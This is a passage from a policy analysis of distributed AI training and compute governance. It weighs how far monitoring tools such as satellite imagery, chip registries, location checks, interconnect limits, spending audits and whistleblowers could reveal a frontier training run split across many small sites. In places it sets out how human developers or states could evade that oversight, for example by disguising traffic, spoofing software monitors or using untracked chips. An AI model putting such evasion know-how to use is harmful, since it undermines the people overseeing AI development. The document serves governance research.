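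The stock of AI chips is far larger than any network would need. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in its 2025 analysis, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold about 12 million by mid-2025. Total capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026. These counts cover chips designed for AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so they exclude the gaming cards that many volunteers own. Even the 880,000 H100s in the most wasteful row of the replica table would be under 3% of the mid-2026 total.

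But almost all of those chips already belong to owners who have other plans for them and are gathering them into bigger sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 alone has a capacity equal to nearly 5% of the mid-2026 stock. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, faster than the stock as a whole has grown. The chips are also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a network that could not use chips in those two countries would have less than a fifth of the total available to it.

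Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could expand by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and that their fast growth could last three to six years. That duration seems too long. A training run on a network the size of Folding@home would use 44 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and one on a network the size of Bitcoin's would use about 6,300 times as much. At 20-fold growth a year, decentralised training would reach the first level in 15 months and the second in about three years. By then, if frontier training runs grow 5-fold a year, they would use about 10^29 FLOP, some 40 times what the Bitcoin-sized network could manage. On these assumptions, decentralised networks would run out of hardware before they caught up with the frontier.

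Growth in frontier training compute may also slow. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers could be using most of the world's AI compute, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. If frontier runs grew 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of new chip capacity, the Bitcoin-sized network would still be behind by a factor of about five after three years.

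The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI assumed. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate, the run would have taken about six days, but the published settings imply that it took about 80 days.

### A company with several large campuses

Power is the main reason a large developer would split a run. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's study of a 10 GW training run. Utilities are also wary of building lines and power plants for one giant customer that might go bankrupt. Several smaller loads in different regions are easier to supply and resell.

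That study's summary mentions a dozen sites, but its detailed plan uses 23, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre ring joins them. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and its chips process a batch every 4.8 seconds. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The sites could then exchange gradients in about 0.22 seconds, adding at most five days to a 100-day run.

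Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together that is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, which excludes about $150 billion of servers. DiLoCo would avoid the need for the fibre, but by the replica rule, training with 23 replicas would take about 1.8 times as much computation. A company that can spend $400 million on a network has little reason to accept the extra computation, which may be why large developers, according to the public record, are buying bandwidth.

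Splitting a training run across sites has other drawbacks. Long links add a point of failure, each site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a single campus can run any future training method, including one that needs constant communication. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to build the largest single sites they could and to split runs mainly above 10 GW. The companies' plans fit this so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed five sites due in 2027 or 2028 with 1.5 to 2.3 GW each.

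Google has more to gain than most companies from training across sites, because it can't otherwise use most of its capacity to train one model. Epoch AI's estimates and projections for autumn 2026 add up to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents across 15 Google sites. That is 1.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2, but the largest of the 15 sites has only about 310,000.

### A company with many small sites

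A cloud company that already owns dozens of modest data centres, or a developer that can't get a large power connection, could start training sooner by using the sites and power already available. Using small sites also limits the damage when one fails, and some contain older chips that nobody wants for a new flagship cluster. Epoch AI cites reuse of old hardware and tolerance of faults as a key motive for Google DeepMind's and Meta's research on low-bandwidth training.

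The disadvantage of using small sites depends on the links between them. With fast private fibre, the company is in the same position as the owner of large campuses, but it has more buildings to connect and less computing power in each. With ordinary links, it incurs the replica penalty and the overhead of cooling, staffing and maintaining many sites. Sites too small to hold a full replica also need pipeline methods, which reduced Pluralis-8B's speed by about a third.

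Using spare chips makes sense only if they are cheap enough to offset the waste. With a penalty of 1.5, an hour on a scattered chip has to cost at least a third less than an hour in a proper cluster. With a penalty of 6, it has to cost at least 83% less. Such discounts might have been plausible in 2025 for machines idle at night, but supply has since tightened. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of chip time rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for AI output as growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An owner with idle chips can probably rent them out for more than they would be worth in a poorly connected training run.

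Generating attempts for reinforcement learning carries no replica penalty, so that is a better use for many small sites.

If large sites needed a licence, or if a government banned large training runs altogether, a company might accept costs that it could not justify on ordinary business grounds.

### A volunteer network

Volunteers and small companies have the most to gain from distributed training, since none of them could train a large model alone. Kryś and colleagues add that people might contribute private data, such as conversations or readings from their cars, if the data could stay on their machines during training.

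Money is the obvious obstacle. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main startups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million. At that year's prices, that would have bought around 4,600 H100s, about 3% of the number needed for the one-site run in the replica table. A network can instead pay contributors with tokens or a share in the model, as Covenant-72B did, but the rewards eventually have to be worth more than contributors could earn by renting out their chips elsewhere.

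Developers can train an open model more easily on donated or centralised compute than by pooling small sites. Open Athena, an organisation that supports open AI science, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in September 2026 on compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and more than any pooled network has used so far. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

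Anyone who only wants to use a strong open model can download one. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to The Epoch Brief. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped publishing weights. Volunteers would then have a much stronger reason to pool their chips, but they would have no more chips than before.

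### Is it a policy problem yet?

A 2025 Transformer article argues that gathering frontier-scale compute in small sites is not feasible. Only about a dozen companies can supply a frontier run, so a government could follow their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. The article also infers that companies consider small sites substantially worse, since they keep building giant ones despite severe power shortages. If future models need ten times as much compute, fewer organisations could gather it in secret.

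Most of this has held up. The main owners' share of compute has grown, the largest sites have increased their lead, and training runs over the internet did not keep to their growth trend in 2026. The claim that fibre construction would be conspicuous is weaker. Google's four-region run counts against it, as does the large amount of "dark fibre" (unused cables already in the ground) that Kryś and colleagues point to in the United States. Transformer itself warned that a shift towards reinforcement learning could remove some of the features that make training easy to monitor.

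Ansari is more pessimistic about the longer term, suggesting that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Ansari also reports the most sceptical view in the literature, Mueller's, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. In the Folding@home comparison, however, hundreds of thousands of volunteers' graphics chips matched only a few thousand specialised ones. This weakens Mueller's objection because it suggests that ordinary computers can't do frontier-scale training and that a regulator could leave nearly all of the world's computers alone.

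A more serious weakness in Transformer's cost argument is that it assumes developers are free to build large sites. At 2025 prices, the 146,000 H100s needed for a one-site run would cost about $4.6 billion, and the 880,000 needed for a run with 10,000 replicas would cost about $27 billion. No company would choose the second while the first was legal. Under a strict limit on large-scale training, however, the alternative to spending $27 billion might be having no such model, and a state or a very rich company could decide that it was worth the money. Rahman (2026) makes this argument in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a modelling study for MIRI, and finds that small sites could in principle pass the compute thresholds at a higher cost. This result extrapolates far beyond any tested scale.

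A strict limit would also stop the frontier from advancing, so a network growing 20-fold a year would close a 2,000-fold gap in about two and a half years instead of five and a half. But a prohibited network probably could not sustain that growth, because it could not recruit contributors publicly as today's open networks do. Besides paying more, a developer who needs six times as much computation would have to obtain and power up to six times as many chips, at a time when the authorities would have good reason to ask where chips were going.

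## What monitoring would still see if no site were large

A developer who trained a frontier model at many small sites would avoid the most conspicuous sign of such training, the giant data centre, but would still leave other evidence. The developer would have to get the chips, pay for them and find people to maintain them, and dividing a run among more sites tends to require more chips, money and staff.

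### Satellite images and power use

Satellite monitoring depends almost entirely on the size of a site. Epoch AI looks for large cooling units, backup generators and substations. A room with 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in MIRI's treaty draft, has none of these. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, those chips would draw about 13 kilowatts. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with about 80,000 households, so 13 kilowatts is roughly what ten homes use on average. Actual H100s are less efficient than the newest chips and would draw somewhat more.

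Electricity records are only a little more useful. Ansari notes that a steady, heavy load could come from AI training, a climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. The open model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. An electricity company might notice one new customer of that size, but not a dozen smaller ones in different towns.

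A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, larger than a room but smaller than a campus, would draw about 8 megawatts, which requires an industrial grid connection and visible cooling equipment. Researchers searching overhead imagery may overlook it, but the utility and the local planning office would know it exists.

### Cloud records and internet traffic

Cloud companies' billing records would show the same chip-hours whatever the size of the sites, because a provider charges for them wherever the machines are. Ansari counts these records among the few monitoring tools that are ready to use. As with customer checks, each provider sees only its own part of a run, and no provider has records of chips in a developer's own buildings.

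Internet traffic is a much weaker source of evidence. Rahman estimates that low-communication training could pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbps at each site, which is less than the average US home connection provides (310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads). Most traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider could see only its volume and destination, and Rahman expects that a determined developer could disguise both.

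A government could instead limit connection speeds. Rahman simulated the hardware cost of a distributed run equivalent to a single-site run of 10^25 FLOP, with every site below the treaty draft's original limit.

| Connection at each site | Simulated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | $13 million |
| 300 Mbps | $19 million |
| 100 Mbps | $31 million |
| 30 Mbps | $119 million |
| 10 Mbps | $2.8 billion |

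The cost rises steeply only at speeds far below what ordinary households have, so the limit would have to apply to nearly everyone. Rahman calls this burden extreme and advises against the limit. The dollar figures are rough because the simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas.

### The interconnect-limit prototype

Traffic is far more informative inside a data centre whose owner has agreed to monitoring. An interconnect limit caps the data that groups of chips may exchange, and is set low enough to prevent large-scale training but high enough for each group to run a finished model.

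Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain why such a gap exists, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group of chips holding one replica must send and receive a complete gradient at every step. At 16 bits per number and 10 seconds per step, that comes to about 270 gigabytes per second. When the same model answers questions, the groups don't need to exchange data. A group of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens per second, sends out only about 1.4 megabytes of text per second.

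The researchers then built a small version with two rented machines, each with two A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbps link. A program on each machine recorded the traffic every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert if traffic stayed above 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbps) or passed 2 gigabytes in an hour.

| Job | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two models | 2–3 gigabytes per second, continuously |
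| DiLoCo training, H = 500 | Almost nothing, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating short videos | Less than 1 megabyte per second, with long gaps |

Ordinary training produced about 200,000 times as much traffic as answering text questions. The training jobs fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the model's design made little difference.

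DiLoCo was the harder test because it is designed to reduce this traffic. It cut total traffic for Llama 3.1 8B about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected it easily, since each synchronisation produced a burst at least 150 times above the alert level.

The result depends on how strict the limit is. Ansari describes an earlier idea, from a US Commerce Department request for comment, to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. The DiLoCo bursts in the prototype would have stayed well below that limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit is a thousand times lower.

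A cap can slow training as well as reveal it. Suppose groups of chips each hold a replica of the 671-billion-parameter model and use Covenant-72B's settings, with the same compression and 30 training steps between exchanges (H = 30). Each message would be about 18 gigabytes, so an exchange would take about 5 hours at 1 megabyte per second in each direction. The 30 steps would take about 5 minutes at 10 seconds per step, so the run would take some 60 times as long. Longer intervals between exchanges would reduce the delay, but nobody has shown that such sparse messages work well with them.

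### How far the prototype can be trusted

The prototype was tested on only four chips, which is a very small test. Data centres that serve large models spread each copy over dozens of chips in several machines, which produces legitimate traffic that the prototype did not have to handle. The test also covered only a basic form of DiLoCo, without the compression that Covenant-72B used.

The software is a more serious problem. It ran on machines that the monitored company would control in real use, so a company that wanted to cheat could alter the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They suggest using it for now as a confidence-building measure within one country, and say that stronger versions would need hardware that proves the readings are genuine and complete. A separate 2026 prototype by Amodo put the limiter on a dedicated network processor.

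Some legitimate work also exceeds the limit. To run a large model, a data centre must first load hundreds of gigabytes of weights. An inspector could permit occasional one-way transfers, or have a trusted server check the weights before they enter the cluster.

Allowing weights in makes reinforcement learning harder to detect, because most of its machines only generate text and occasionally receive new weights. Cursor's updates of about 5 gigabytes would have set off the hourly alert, but AuroraRL's updates of 0.2 gigabytes, for a much smaller model, might not have. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, and they accept that a limit may not work against either.

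### Registered and unregistered sites

An interconnect limit can help show whether a registered data centre is secretly training a model, but not whether an unregistered data centre exists, because nobody has put a monitor there. Discussions of distributed training often conflate these two questions, and readers could easily mistake the prototype's success against DiLoCo for an answer to both.

Rahman's 40 Mbps is 5 megabytes per second, five times the prototype's limit. That traffic would call for an explanation in a registered data centre whose operator claims to use it only for answering questions, but on the public internet it would look like a few people streaming films.

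The limit still affects hidden sites indirectly. If inspectors can prevent secret training on registered chips, a developer who wants to train secretly needs unregistered ones. That makes the rules about which sites must register, and the records of where chips go, more important.

### Why MIRI added a memory limit

MIRI changed the registration rule in its treaty draft in April 2026. The original definition measured a cluster's capacity only by computing speed. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have exactly that much, at 80 gigabytes each.

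Memory matters because each site in a DiLoCo run normally holds a whole replica, including the optimiser's extra numbers for every weight:

largest model at one site = memory ÷ bytes needed per weight

Rahman estimates that 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters, which implies about 14 bytes per parameter. Under the old definition, a site could hold a model with about 240 billion parameters while staying within the limit on computing speed.

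At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. A 91-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 18 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter, to use the same computation, and would end up worse than the larger model. To train the larger model, the developer could split each replica among several sites, which would then have to exchange activations for every piece of text.

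In its April announcement, MIRI estimated the effect as five times as many sites and nearly double the cost. In the full study, published in May, Rahman kept the fivefold increase in sites but estimated that the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by only about 50%. That would add about $15 million to the simulated cost of $31 million, which would not stop a large company. The additional sites matter more, since each one needs premises, deliveries and maintenance.

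These figures may overstate how much of an obstacle the limit is. Developers often train a small model on more data than the usual rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Rahman also acknowledges that the study's measure of quality penalizes moderate cases too heavily. The five-fold figure comes from the same extrapolation as the costs.

Rahman expects the limit to burden few legitimate users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But eight B200s already exceed the limit on computing speed, and as chips improve, more ordinary servers will have to register unless the limits rise.

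### Chip sales and registries

Splitting a training run across sites usually increases the number of chips it needs, so records of chip sales remain useful at any site size. For this reason, Rahman considers a chip registry especially effective against distributed training.

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record who owns it from the factory until someone destroys it. Ansari compares this with the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the relevant level in 2023, so officials would start the registry at a small number of sites. They can already search customs data for chips moving through unusual intermediary countries.

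How complete the registry has to be depends on the run it is meant to prevent. The table assumes H100s working for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, and a world stock of 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The last row includes Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas.

| Training run | H100s needed | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, one site | 290 | 0.001% |
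| 10^25 FLOP, one site | 2,900 | 0.01% |
| 10^26 FLOP, one site | 29,000 | 0.1% |
| Grok 4's size, one site | 146,000 | 0.5% |
| Grok 4's size, 10,000 replicas | 880,000 | 2.8% |

If a registry missed 1% of the world's chips, the missing chips could not support a scattered run of Grok 4's size, at least in 100 days. They could support about ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, before any loss from splitting the chips across sites. No realistic registry could account for enough chips to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's treaty draft would permit. Registries are therefore much better at enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

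Chip records would also be incomplete from the start. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching China and other countries in violation of US export rules, but says nobody knows how many. MIRI's draft treaty would have governments locate and begin tracking a very large percentage of existing chips when it took effect. That would be a huge task, and owners who intended to cheat would have a strong reason not to cooperate.

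### Location checks

A location check tests whether a chip is at the location recorded for it in a registry. The leading method uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

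maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make it appear nearer as long as the key has not left the chip. Using several landmarks can narrow down where the chip is.

The method appears affordable. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends combining these checks with physical inspections to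 follow up leads, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind. In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the company could carry them out. Nvidia already sells a tool that could indicate which country its customers' chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

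However, the bill would do little about distributed training, because its purpose is to stop smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that applies to chips exported to a foreign country, or transferred to or within one, so it would not cover a network of small sites in the United States. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose one of several mechanisms, so the final rule might not include location checks.

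Even a worldwide system would show only where the chips are, not whether they are training a model together. The most useful signs of joint training would be a chip that responds from somewhere other than its registered site and a large group of chips that stop responding. Rahman argues that the second sign would alert the authorities even if they could not find the chips.

### Chips that nobody tracks

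Most installed chips do not run location checks, and it is unclear how many could. Rahman says the necessary mechanisms do not exist on current hardware and that many chips already in use lack the firmware to add them. Transformer reports better prospects for Nvidia's recent chips. It cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who says Nvidia's documentation shows that the required key is already in the processors, and an IAPS estimate that the feature could be ready in as little as six months. These views are compatible if a firmware update could add the checks to recent chips but not older ones.

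If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold after a tracking rule began would make up about 60% of all capacity after one year and 85% after two. But a rule that started in mid-2026 and covered only new chips would have left 31 million H100-equivalents untracked until they wore out, more than 30 times the number in the largest run in the table above. Rahman adds that newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so older hardware could supplement a tracked cluster.

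A meter built into each chip would provide better evidence than the chip's location, because it could count operations wherever the chip was. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version and another 4 years before enough chips have it. By then, chip production may be less concentrated, and a US rule would not bind factories in China.

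### Spending

Unregistered chips still cost money. Rahman estimates that a run spread across small sites would need about $441 million of hardware to match the training computation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), and about $3.8 billion to reach 10^26 FLOP. These figures exclude staff and premises. Financial investigators could look for large chip purchases split into smaller ones, as banks do for cash deposits.

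Whether a purchase stands out depends on who makes it. An unknown company that spent $441 million on AI chips would attract attention from suppliers and banks. For Anthropic, the same amount would be less than 5% of its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure by late 2026. To find a hidden run at a company of that size, auditors would have to compare what it bought with what it says it is using, site by site.

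At low compute thresholds, monitoring would find hardly anything. Rahman estimates that the hardware for 10^24 FLOP costs $1.6 million, an amount many ordinary businesses could spend on computers without drawing attention. A volunteer network may involve no large purchase, since its contributors buy their own machines. If the network pays them, though, somebody has to fund the payments.

### Staff and other insiders

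A single data centre can keep a secret project within one building and a small team. Hundreds of sites need people to rent the premises, install the machines and replace broken parts, and any of them might talk. If n people know about a project and each has the same independent chance p of reporting it, then:

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of revealing the project, it stays secret with 90% probability when 10 people know about it, 37% when 100 do, and less than 1% when 500 do. The formula assumes that people act independently, which they don't, and a technician may not know what the machines are for, but it shows why the number of people matters so much.

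The number of sites depends on the size of the run. In its April announcement, MIRI said that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites. That is about right for the largest runs, since 880,000 H100s in groups of 16 would fill 55,000 sites. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needed about 4,700 sites, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needed only 34 under the old definition, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit. A small, loyal team could look after 34 sites, so the memory limit is more valuable than its effect on cost suggests.

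Rewards and legal protection can make people more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for violations of chip export rules, with confidentiality and protection from retaliation (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026 (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. The programme would need no new hardware and could start at once.

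An open volunteer network is even easier to monitor. A government official with suitable machines could have joined the Covenant-72B training run, which required no approval. Participants receive the shared weights and everyone's updates, which are better evidence than satellite images. A network that admitted only trusted members could keep officials out, but it would be harder to expand.

### Inspections

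Inspectors can enter a small site as easily as a large one if they have the address. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use because it needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of work and cannot be continuous. Rahman cites an arrangement between the United States and Russia for 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities, which ran from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, visiting 170 sites would take more than nine years, so inspectors would need leads from chip records, payments or informants.

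Rehman, who writes as a non-specialist, objects to the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits and argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can clear the site first.

In a DiLoCo run, each site normally has a complete copy of the model, so inspectors who visited one site could learn how large the model is and how well it performs. They might also find the addresses with which the site exchanges updates. Rahman therefore expects that discovering even one site could expose the rest.

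### When a state protects the project

All of this evidence is weaker when a government runs or shelters the training. The government can hide the spending in a secret budget, punish staff who talk and refuse entry to inspectors. It may also have its own chip factories. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but only slightly effective against states. The rating for a chip registry with location checks drops from high against private groups to medium against states, and the memory limit and short-notice inspections rate medium against both. These ratings are Rahman's untested judgments.

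Other governments would have to rely on their intelligence agencies, the chips they had sold to that country, and any inspection rights they had negotiated. Rahman concludes that a determined state could evade any single method, but that several together could reveal its project. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. Its argument is strongest for frontier-scale runs with thousands of sites, and much weaker for a state that needs only a few dozen sites to reach 10^25 FLOP.

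Ansari suggests a more modest standard, based on nuclear inspections. Chips do not have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. A state could still cheat, but would risk being caught.

### Stopping a run

Finding one site does not stop the training. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue when some of its learners disappear, so closing one of 34 equal sites would reduce the developer's computing power by about 3%. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network instead of visiting sites one at a time.

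If one organisation runs the project, the authorities can order it to stop, and cloud companies can suspend its accounts. Kryś and colleagues worry more about fully decentralised networks, which could reorganise themselves around missing machines and would have nobody whom the authorities could order to stop. But the large training runs over the internet so far have had central parts that the authorities could target, such as Covenant-72B's validator and the machines that Pluralis ran for Agora.

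Ansari describes another proposal, in which chips would have licences that expire and would run at 1% of their normal speed without a current one. A government could then refuse to renew the licences and stop a network without finding it. Existing chips don't have this feature, and many countries would object to giving the United States, or anyone else, the power to switch off their computers.

Stopping the training would also not destroy the model. Every site with a full replica has a copy of the weights from the last exchange, and one surviving copy is enough to resume training later or to use the model as it is. Using it at large scale would still take many chips, which would give the authorities another chance to intervene.

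The table compares the evidence available against the three kinds of developer, assuming that no government is protecting them.

| Evidence | Depends on a large site? | Company with several large campuses | Company with many small sites | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Yes | Strong | Weak, better for sites of several megawatts | Very weak |
| Cloud records | No | Strong for rented chips | Partial if it uses several providers | Weak, unless contributors rent their chips |
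| Internet traffic | No | Weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Interconnect limit | No, but the site must be registered | Useful once the hardware is secure | Useful only at registered sites | Little use |
| Chip sales and registry | No | Strong | Strong for new chips, weak for old ones | Weak, especially for gaming cards |
| Location checks | No | Useful for confirming records | Useful for new chips that move or go silent | Weak |
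| Spending | No | Strong, but a side project could be lost in the total | Strong for a new company, weaker for a giant | Weak |
| Staff and insiders | No, and more sites help | Moderate | Strong if there are hundreds of sites | Strong if anyone can join |
| Inspections | No, but inspectors need an address | Strong | Strong after a lead | Moderate after a lead |
| Order to stop | No | Strong | Strong once officials identify the owner | Weak if nobody coordinates the run |
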